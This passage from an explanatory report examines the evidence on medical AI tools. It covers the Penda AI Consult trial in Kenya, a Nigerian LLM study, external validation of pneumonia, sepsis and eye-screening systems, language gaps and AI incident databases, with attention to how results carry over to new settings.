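The headline figures spread faster than these details. The Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu notes in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026) that *Time* magazine covered the figures, and he warns against celebrating before the evidence is complete.

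### The randomised trial

Penda's trial began four days after the first study ended and used nearly the same tool. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which officers had the tool then decided whether each patient's treatment had failed. They counted it as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

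Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it, with a 95% range of 0.55 to 1.08. The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were lower. The University of Birmingham's press release gives the raw percentages and NPR reports a 23% decrease, so a reader who saw only one would get a misleading picture of the results.

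Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it may have arisen because the two groups of officers saw different proportions of their patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The example below uses these patient numbers with invented failure rates. It assumes that treatment fails more often at Zimmerman, perhaps because its patients are sicker, and that the tool prevents a quarter of failures at every clinic.

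| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3% of 1,088 patients | 4% of 401 patients |
| Pipeline | 0.75% of 90 patients | 1% of 585 patients |
| Both clinics together | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often, an example of Simpson's paradox. The adjusted estimate largely avoids this problem by comparing officers within the same clinic. It also gives less weight to each patient of a very busy officer, so one officer with many failures has less effect on it than on the raw count.

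The adjusted estimate is better, though it relies on a statistical model and on 196 failures in 16 clinics. A rough 95% range for the raw odds ratio is 0.81 to 1.43, which overlaps the adjusted range. Missing patients add some doubt, because the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. If a third of the extra 32 patients lost from the tool group had failed treatment, that group would have had about ten more failures. In absolute terms, the trial estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

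### Why better notes did not become measurably better outcomes

The notes also improved in the trial. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Several things could have kept this improvement from benefiting patients, or hidden the benefit if there was one.

Treatment failure was rare to begin with. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the press release that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up on their own, so better reasoning changes few outcomes. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, another researcher on the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

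Two weeks is also too short to detect some benefits, because an officer who finds high blood pressure or an infant's heart defect may prevent harm years later. The outcome also partly measures patient satisfaction. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. An officer who follows the tool's advice and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic may therefore see more patients return, and the trial would count some of those returns as failures.

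The tool probably influenced the comparison group too. Half of Penda's officers had been using it until days before the trial, and Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool learned from it, since their first drafts set off fewer red alerts as the weeks passed. Officers who had learned those habits before being assigned to the group without the tool would have kept them. Officers in the same clinic also talk to each other, so the habits could have spread to others in that group.

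The notes may have improved while the care mostly did not. The trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

### The same patients, judged twice

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested that possibility directly, with 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The users had a narrower training than Penda's officers. They were community health extension workers, whose three-year diploma concentrates on outreach and basic care. A worker examined each patient and wrote a plan, a language model commented on it, and the worker wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the same patient from scratch, gave the actual treatment,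 and later graded both plans without knowing which was which. Each patient served as their own comparison, so the team randomised only which plan the physician read first. (A software error fixed that order for the first few weeks, and the physicians' grades come from the patients seen afterwards.)

The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said that the model had helped them give better care. However, the physicians found an error in 64% of the first plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

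Academic doctors who read only the records of 59 patients found errors in 63% of the first plans and 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had met these patients found errors in 93% and 90%, a drop that could be due to chance. The team had picked these patients because their first plans looked especially harmful or because the ratings had changed a lot, so they don't represent the rest. The two groups of doctors disagreed mostly about people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued extra treatment more. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, while the treating physicians may have had a better idea of who would keep taking the pills.

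Penda's reviewers also worked from records, so part of the 13% and 16% improvements may appear only in the notes. A ministry should give less weight to a supplier's figures based on reviewed notes than to ratings by someone who saw the patients.

The Kano team also ran laboratory tests for three common conditions. After the model's comments, the workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found one case each. In the malaria case they nearly missed, the model had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug. An expert who reviewed only the model's output would have rated it safe, even though the plan got worse. The study also ran in the dry season, when under 3% of the patients tested had malaria,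 and dropping malaria tests would be much riskier during the rains.

Abaluck and colleagues also found that the workers in Kano caught very little of the model's bad advice, which matters because plans for AI in clinics often count on a human to catch it. The model made about 3.8 recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have moved the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The workers followed a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed moved the plan closer, compared with the 53% expected if they had picked at random.

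### What the safety findings can rule out

In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs tied to red alerts, the most serious kind. The panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of these visits, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice unjustified in 716 visits. At most 195 of those could be visits where the officer followed the advice fully, so the panel faulted at least 521 (about 65%) of the other 805 decisions. Ignoring warnings loses much of the benefit of the good ones but also protects patients from the 42 bad ones. Both the benefit and the harm could be larger where staff defer more to the tool.

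The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. With no attributed events among 4,693 patients, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such events at about 1 in 1,600. This limit assumes the reviewers could recognise harm caused by the tool. Comparing outcomes with and without the tool avoids that assumption but needs far more patients. There were 14 deaths and admissions with the tool and 17 without, and the adjusted range for its effect runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof that the tool is equally safe.

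Other studies have looked for harmful advice from AI Consult, and their results depend heavily on who looked. Many of the trial's researchers also worked on *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), in which physicians reviewed visits from 2024.

| Who looked | When | What they checked | Harmful or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's own quality team | Early 2024, first version | 99 outputs | None |
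| Physician panel | July to September 2024 | 1,469 visits | 115 (7.8%) |
| Staff filing safety reports | January to April 2025, second version | 7 reports from about 20,600 visits with the tool | None |
| The trial's expert panel | April to July 2025, second version | 1,000 outputs tied to red alerts | 42 (4.2%) |

If the true rate had been 7.8%, an audit of 99 outputs would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding nothing. Unless the tool got much worse within a few months, Penda's team and the outside physicians used different standards. The table also doesn't show that the second version was safer than the first, because one panel reviewed whole visits and the other reviewed only red alerts.

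The 2024 review also comes closest to measuring how much bad advice gets past staff. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) ended up in the final notes. By comparison, the invented 1% and 20% in the ministry's example look optimistic, although a harmful recommendation in a note may not injure a patient.

Red alerts also do not show when the tool gives false reassurance. Korom and colleagues' reviewers found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last treatment signal was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Green signals a lower risk of error, but an officer who takes it as clearance will sometimes be wrong. In three of the seven safety reports from the tool group, the software had failed to suggest a safer course. One involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

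### What carries over to other clinics

The trial took place in one private, urban network, Penda, which audits and reviews its clinicians' work and gives them feedback through the same record system. Earlier automatic reminders and other quality work had already raised Penda's adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Its clinics have on-site laboratories and pharmacies. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, for whom bad advice could do the most damage, and anyone the researchers could not telephone.

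Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with fewer resources, because Penda's good care left little to improve. That is plausible, but these clinics also tend to lack the support factors that make a warning useful. The trial can't show which effect is stronger, since none of its 16 clinics was rural or public. Its estimate of τ, 0.22 on the log odds ratio scale, describes differences within Penda, not between countries. Even within Penda, the range for τ was 0.01 to 0.67, which is consistent with clinics being practically identical or very different.

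The tool would also be somewhat different in another country. Penda wrote Kenyan guidelines and facts about its own clinics into the model's instructions. Even so, one clinician quoted in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* complained that the tool sometimes recommended medicines that aren't available in Kenya. A ministry elsewhere would have to rewrite those instructions, and the new version would not have been tested on patients.

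### From one model version to the next

The trial used GPT-4o, which is already an old model. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for one point in time and expect later models to reason better. Penda built the tool so that the model can be replaced without other changes, so people may assume that a newer model would improve it with no downside.

A more capable model can still make a clinical tool worse. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is too late once the officer has explained the plan to the patient. Replies slowed down during the first month of the rollout, and engineers had to rework the software to get them under three seconds. A new model may also interpret the same instructions differently and raise red alerts more often, which matters because officers who see too many alerts stop reading them.

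Better advice can also make officers less careful. Suppose the old model gives dangerous advice in 4 of every 1,000 visits and officers catch 60% of it, so dangerous advice gets through in 1.6 visits. The new model gives dangerous advice in only 2 of every 1,000 visits, but officers have learned to trust it and catch just 10%, so it gets through in 1.8. These numbers are invented, and they illustrate only that testing the model alone can't establish whether the harm rate went up or down.

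Some of the trial's findings depend on patients rather than software, so they should stay valid for longer. Without the tool, treatment failed for about 20 patients in 1,000 within two weeks, by the trial's definition. No model could prevent more failures than that in clinics like Penda's, but the trial doesn't put a similar limit on the harm a model could cause.

Penda's software already includes a cheap way to check a new version, which Korom and colleagues call shadow mode. The model reads the notes and the system stores its replies without showing them to anyone. A ministry could run the old and new models this way on the same visits for a few weeks and pay physicians to review the cases where their advice differs. This would measure how the advice changes, but officers' responses can be measured only once they see the new advice, so the ministry should watch the first weeks after a switch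 as closely as a new launch.

### How to state the scope of a result

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a standard form for claims like Penda's. The 2026 paper sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give people access to AI, and treats a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, task, setting and model. A well-scoped claim names the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its range, the comparison and the period, and adds that anything beyond this needs more evidence. Penda's result in that form would read roughly like this:

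A trial at 16 private clinics in and near Nairobi tested AI Consult 2.0 with GPT-4o between April and July 2025. Among patients without emergencies, the estimated odds of treatment failure within 14 days were 23% lower when clinical officers had the tool than when they had the same record system without it (95% range 45% lower to 8% higher). Further evidence is needed on the tool's effect at other clinics, with other models and over longer periods.

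A result that names the comparison group and the model version is clumsier than "AI cuts treatment failures by 23%", but much harder to misuse. A ministry could ask every supplier to report these details on the same form. Blanks would be informative, particularly where the supplier can't name the comparison group or the model version.

The guidelines also call for a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI, which is stricter than usual. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.) The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors in the first Penda study meet this threshold, with p-values of about 0.001. The reduction in errors with diagnostic tests (0.034) and the trial's main result (0.13) do not.

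For harm, the form needs a second sentence that gives an upper limit. Penda's could be that reviewers attributed no serious event to the tool among 4,693 patients, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. Under the guidelines, researchers should count harms in both groups with the same instruments and include slow ones such as lost skills and over-reliance. Twelve weeks is too short to observe those. Agweyu and colleagues worry that steady reliance on the tool could erode officers' skills, but in the earlier study the number of red alerts on first drafts fell, which suggests that officers were learning, at least over a few weeks.

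Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better research, as the paper itself acknowledges.

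## What happened when AI systems were moved to new sites and languages

A randomised trial like the Kenyan one takes time and money, so a ministry will often have to judge a system that nobody has tested that way. External validation is cheaper. Researchers run a finished system on records from a place not involved in building it and compare its accuracy there with the developer's figure. They need only the system's inputs, such as X-rays or blood results, and a reliable record of which patients turned out to be ill.

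The developer's performance figure usually comes from patients left out of the training data. Those patients went to the same hospitals and were scanned on the same machines as the training patients, so any quirk of the hospital appears in both the training and test data. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a system can then score well without having the skill the score is supposed to measure.

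Three measures come up repeatedly. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Both depend on how high a score must be for the system to flag a patient. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on that threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

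### Pneumonia on X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image-recognition networks on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) clinical centre and Mount Sinai in New York. They kept a third set, from Indiana, for testing. The three sets contained 158,323 images in total.

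| Trained on | AUC for new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Accuracy fell by more than chance would explain in three of the five moves. The other two, from a single hospital to Indiana, were inconclusive because only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia.

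The jointly trained network's score of 0.931 overstated how well it detected pneumonia. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so a rule that ignored the images and gave everyone from Mount Sinai a higher score reached 0.861. A network could also identify either hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, partly from a metal marker that technicians place in the corner. When tested on one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital couldn't help, the jointly trained network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital.

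Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% at each, the model's AUC was 0.739 for new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 for new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A high AUC reported by a supplier can therefore be a reason for suspicion, especially if the supplier pooled data from very different hospitals.

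The hospitals also differed in their patients and in what they counted as pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Many of its patients were too unstable to travel to the X-ray department, whereas Indiana's were all outpatients. A later paper, *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*, tested four standard neural networks on X-rays of children from two Chinese hospitals. On the data from Hainan, where doctors had confirmed the type of pneumonia with laboratory and clinical evidence, the average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was up to 0.19 lower than on a widely used public set from Guangzhou. Some of that drop may reflect stricter labels rather than worse performance, and the F1 score alone can't show how much.

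### Equal accuracy, more false alarms

Prevalence is the share of people who have a disease. Even if a system is exactly as accurate in the new place as in the old one, a change in prevalence alters what its alarms mean. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity everywhere, and two districts each screen 10,000 people:

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
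| Cases flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 50% | 8% |

In general, where *p* is the prevalence,

share of alarms that are true = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

In the first district, half of the alarms are real. In the second, there are 11 false alarms for each real one, and staff will probably learn to ignore the alarms. Moving a system from the second district to the first makes each alarm more likely to be real but raises the number of missed cases from 10 to 100, which may be the greater danger in a country with a lot of disease.

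In the X-ray study, the network trained at NIH caught 95% of pneumonia cases at both hospitals and cleared a similarly small share of patients without pneumonia (25% at NIH and 21% at Mount Sinai). But 40% of its alarms were true at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.5% at NIH. It caught the same share of cases at both hospitals because the researchers reset the alarm threshold for each one. A clinic that uses a system's factory settings may not get that adjustment.

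Prevalence is the easiest difference to handle. A forecaster who knows the local prevalence can put it into the formula without testing anything, much as with reweighting. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same after the move, and often they don't.

### A sepsis alarm in four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when doctors recognise it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2021 external validation by University of Michigan researchers, along with studies from other health systems, found two problems. The model did poorly at telling patients with sepsis from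 those without it, and its risk scores didn't match how often sepsis occurred. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already, so the warning adds little.

In 2022, Epic replaced its sepsis model with one that each hospital can tune on its own past patients, and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had just switched to the new model. They set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

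| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off the alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alarms that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

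The new model outperformed the old one at every site. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. The new model also roughly matched or exceeded the developer's figure. So external validation can confirm a supplier's claims, and one version's poor performance is weak evidence about how the next will perform.

The sites still differed a great deal. Each AUC has a standard error of only about 0.005, so almost all the spread comes from real differences between sites, with a between-site standard deviation (τ) of roughly 0.045. The forecast AUC for a fifth health system would range from about 0.77 to 0.97, and four sites are too few to make even that range reliable. The false alarm rate varied fourfold. Copying another hospital's alarm threshold could also cause serious errors, since Michigan needed a score of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37.

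Accuracy was highest at MetroHealth, a hospital that serves many poorer patients, and lowest at the two elite referral centres. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections that patients bring from home than those that develop in hospital among very sick people. A system therefore doesn't necessarily get worse when it moves to a hospital with poorer patients. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on more than prevalence. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alarms were correct because so few patients without sepsis set them off.

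The model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. If we count those patients as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases, not 60%. The drop could be larger at a hospital with a slower laboratory. Every site also tuned the model on its own records, so we can learn little from these results about a hospital that has no usable records to tune it on.

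### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy damages the back of the eye and can cause blindness, but treatment works if it is found in time. Thailand had only about 200 retina specialists when Google brought in a system that grades photographs of the eye for signs of the disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics that used it, in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Google ran the research with the Ministry of Public Health in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to its article *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

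Poor images and slow internet connections caused much of the trouble. The system can't grade a photograph that is too dark or blurred, so the nurse has to take another or send the patient to a specialist, and a slow upload delays everyone waiting. Neither problem shows up when a developer tests the system on good photographs. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a newsletter letter about the study, concluded that the technology was not yet working well in practice. Observation and interviews are good ways to find such problems but can't measure how often each one led to a missed diagnosis.

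A larger study tested the system in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients and reports 94.7% accuracy for disease that threatens sight. A system can grade photographs well and still be hard to use, so this result doesn't contradict the nurses. Accuracy can also overstate how well a system works when few patients have the disease. If 5% had it, a system that cleared everybody would be 95% accurate. Regional specialists reread every image as a safeguard, so the study can't show how safe the system would be where nobody could do that.

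The programme referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included ungradable photographs and poor eyesight as well as disease. At that rate, a ministry that screened 100,000 people would need 31,500 specialist appointments. The United Nations panel reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for the disease in India, and credits the results partly to an existing network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. Mukundan and colleagues argue that there is good evidence that software can detect the disease in photographs, but that using it to decide on referrals in a particular clinic needs further evidence from that clinic.

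These cases suggest a different local check for each way in which two sites can differ:

| What differs | Example | Local check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Sepsis that begins in hospital instead of at home | Measure accuracy separately for each main group of patients |
| Measurement | Scanner markings, or a looser definition of pneumonia | Have two clinicians apply one written definition to a sample of local records |
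| Prevalence | Pneumonia in 34% of X-rays or in 1.2% | Count local cases and use the formula |
| Workflow | Late blood counts, dark photographs, slow uploads | Watch a clinic for several days and time each step |

### Languages with little training data

Moving to a new language can affect software that reads and writes text as much as moving to a new hospital. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers train and tune their models for a small fraction of them. The UN panel finds that even models built for dozens of languages perform well in only a few, and recent studies indicate that the gaps between languages are not narrowing. Models also produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English.

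*Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* (2026) compared models on four clinical tasks, including answering patients' questions and diagnosing glaucoma, in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian. Here too, performance fell consistently from the languages with the most training data to those with the least. Other languages have much less training data than Malay, Thai and Persian, so the drop could be larger in a language such as Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

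The UN panel gives examples of errors in medical machine translation into or out of Tigrinya. Software has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes, and a sentence telling a patient about intravenous antibiotics came out as "intravenous insecticides". The last mistake may be the least dangerous, because any nurse would notice that it makes no sense, whereas diabetes is an ordinary thing to read in a patient's notes. These examples can't give an error rate without a count of the correct translations.

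The size of the problem depends on the language of the text the model receives. Penda's clinical officers typed their notes in English, so a patient's own language affected the software only through what the officer wrote down. A chatbot that patients write to directly has to handle whatever language they use. If the ministry's assistant reads English notes in one district and translated notes in another, each district needs its own forecast.

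Adapting a system to its setting seems to help. The panel cites an AI assistant in a national health app that reached 93% diagnostic accuracy when sorting patients on first contact, against 85% for a comparable foreign product, or 7 errors per 100 patients instead of 15. Rwandan health workers also responded well to a tool that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, but their approval is weak evidence of accuracy, as the Nigerian study showed.

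A ministry could test this fairly cheaply before launch. Local clinicians would write 200 cases in both languages, and doctors would grade the model's advice without knowing which version it received. Because the cases are the same in both languages, any gap beyond chance would come from the language or the translation, not from case difficulty. The test still wouldn't capture how patients write, with spelling mistakes and two languages in one message.

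### From lost accuracy to harm

A forecaster can use these studies to adjust an error rate. Comparing errors shows the size of a drop more clearly than comparing accuracy. In the X-ray study, the accuracy of the network trained on both hospitals fell from 0.93 at the hospitals where it was trained to 0.82 in Indiana. This means it put an ill and a healthy patient in the wrong order 18.5% of the time instead of 6.9%, or 2.7 times as often. In the two significant drops among the networks trained on a single hospital, errors rose by factors of 1.2 and 1.4. The foreign health app made about twice as many errors as the local one. The sepsis model, by contrast, made about half as many ranking errors at its best site as Epic's own figures implied.

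Multiplying the error rate by one to three therefore seems a reasonable starting point when a system moves between hospitals, though this range is based on only a handful of cases. All seven American health systems in the two large studies had electronic records and modern equipment. None of these comparisons covers a system built in a rich country and moved to a clinic with one officer and unreliable power, where the factor could be much larger.

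The multiplier applies to the software's mistakes, which are only one part of the harm rate. Suppose sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% for a disease that 1,000 patients have, so the system misses 200 of them instead of 100. If staff would find 70% of the missed cases anyway, 30 more patients go untreated. If staff trust the system and stop looking, 100 more do. External validation on stored records gives the same result in both situations, because nobody acts on the output.

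Wong and colleagues also tested whether the sepsis model gave its warning before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. It was nearly as accurate by that standard, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, and its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors. They didn't measure whether fewer patients died. Catching one case within the next 12 hours meant dealing with 21 to 35 alerts, and accuracy figures don't include the staff time this takes from other patients.

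### Describing the setting before the test

People who worked at the site could see many of these problems. A Thai nurse, for example, could have told a developer about the internet connection. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes collecting such knowledge before anyone chooses a test. An evaluation team interviews the people who will use, manage or be affected by the system, studies the workflow, and writes a short document called a context brief. For each concern, the brief names something an evaluator could observe. It also lists the team's assumptions and separates questions the team can answer by examining the software's output from those that need observation on site.

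Their example is a railway company that wants AI to rank job applicants. Managers worry that staff will rely on the tool too much and lose skills. The team describes how that might happen, for instance if busy recruiters read only the names at the top of the list. Testing the ranking alone would not reveal this problem. The ministry could test a worry that "officers will stop checking doses" by measuring the share of deliberately wrong doses that officers correct, before the launch and six months later.

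The railway example illustrates the process but doesn't show whether organisations that follow it make better forecasts. A thorough brief could also delay a useful tool for months. That delay seems worthwhile for a system that will run in 200 clinics, and a shorter brief with ten interviews would probably identify the worst problems.

A brief for one site helps the next only if both record the same things. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, sort evidence into three layers. Benchmarks give abstract knowledge of what a model can do. Pilots and incident reports give contextual knowledge of one setting. Systematic knowledge comes from following many sites over time with comparable measures, as epidemiologists do with disease. The Thai fieldwork provides contextual knowledge. The sepsis study is a small step into systematic knowledge, since its four sites applied the same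 definition of sepsis and the same alarm rule, which made it possible to estimate τ.

Schwartz and Waters plan to produce such evidence through a forum that runs large trials, in which remote volunteers do realistic tasks, and turns the results into regular indicators. The trials could show how much people vary in their use of the same system. But remote volunteers don't face queues of patients or power cuts, so the indicators would still need to be checked in real clinics.

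Regulators could require what Mukundan and colleagues call a "validity case", in which an institution states exactly what it claims a system can do, gives the evidence and explains its limits. If the evidence falls short, the institution has to narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made. Under that rule, a supplier with good results from American hospitals could sell its product to the ministry for a supervised pilot but not yet for every clinic.

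### Who can run the tests

Dias's policy brief *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains why developing countries often can't do this work themselves. It draws partly on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. The brief uses "assurance" to mean assessing whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result.

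Existing tests often don't suit new sites and languages. A widely used test of social bias covers race, gender, religion and several other traits but not caste, so it misses one of the main forms of discrimination in India. To adapt it, Indian evaluators had to check the questions by hand, employ people to judge their relevance, translate them into seven languages, verify the translations and devise new measures before running any experiments. Africa has between 1,500 and 3,000 languages, too many to repeat this work for each one.

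Money and equipment are also scarce. Access to a commercial model for testing can cost thousands of dollars, and large evaluations need a lot of computing power. Dias cites research that found 75% of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and suitable data centres in only 33 countries. Many of the people interviewed called the lack of computing power a major obstacle.

The ministry may find it harder to find out which patients were really ill than to get enough computing power. Checking a finished system against a few thousand local records takes far less computing power than building one or running a large benchmark. But a clinic without a laboratory may have no reliable diagnosis to compare with the software's answer, and X-rays, blood tests or a second doctor could cost more than the computing.

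The number of patients needed is another obstacle. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need about 140 people who have the disease. They must examine 1,400 patients to find them if 10% have the disease, and 14,000 if 1% do. One district could manage the first study but probably not the second. Dias recommends that developing countries pool resources and share what they learn. Diagnostic records are a good place to start, provided the countries first agree on what counts as a case.

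## Incident reports and what they leave out

Several organisations have collected thousands of public reports of harm from AI systems, and a ministry that can't afford its own tests can read them for free. The number of reports for one country or one kind of system isn't a reliable measure of danger, because an event enters a collection only if somebody noticed the harm, blamed an AI system for it and published an account. People are least likely to do all three in places that have no other data.

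### How an event gets into a collection

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles, which editors review. It had 1,460 incidents by mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The editors follow a handbook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which lists five questions. Is there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm, meaning that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it? Was there real harm, or a near miss in which only outside intervention prevented harm? Does at least one source support the essentials?

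If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice, that counts as a near miss. A pharmacist stopping a wrong dose would presumably count too, if the case were published. A study that reports a pattern without identifying individual cases usually goes in as an "issue", a separate category for hazards. The 42 unsafe outputs that an expert panel found in the Kenyan trial would therefore probably add no incidents.

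The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events, about 1,000 a day, into incidents (someone was harmed), hazards (someone plausibly could be) and unrelated news. The page gives both 10 and 30 as the number of events kept each day. By mid-2026 the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It gathers articles about an event for four days, so a later article is likely to create a duplicate entry.

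A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also covers disputes over matters such as job losses and misleading marketing. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024.

Incident counts can differ greatly between collections. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three collections and removed duplicates and reports without harm, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. It also checked 1,901 of these against the securities filings of the companies that supplied or used the systems,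 and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901.

It can be unclear what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025), written by editors of the database, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Its exact start and end dates are also unknown, which makes it hard to assign to a year.

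### A continent with few entries

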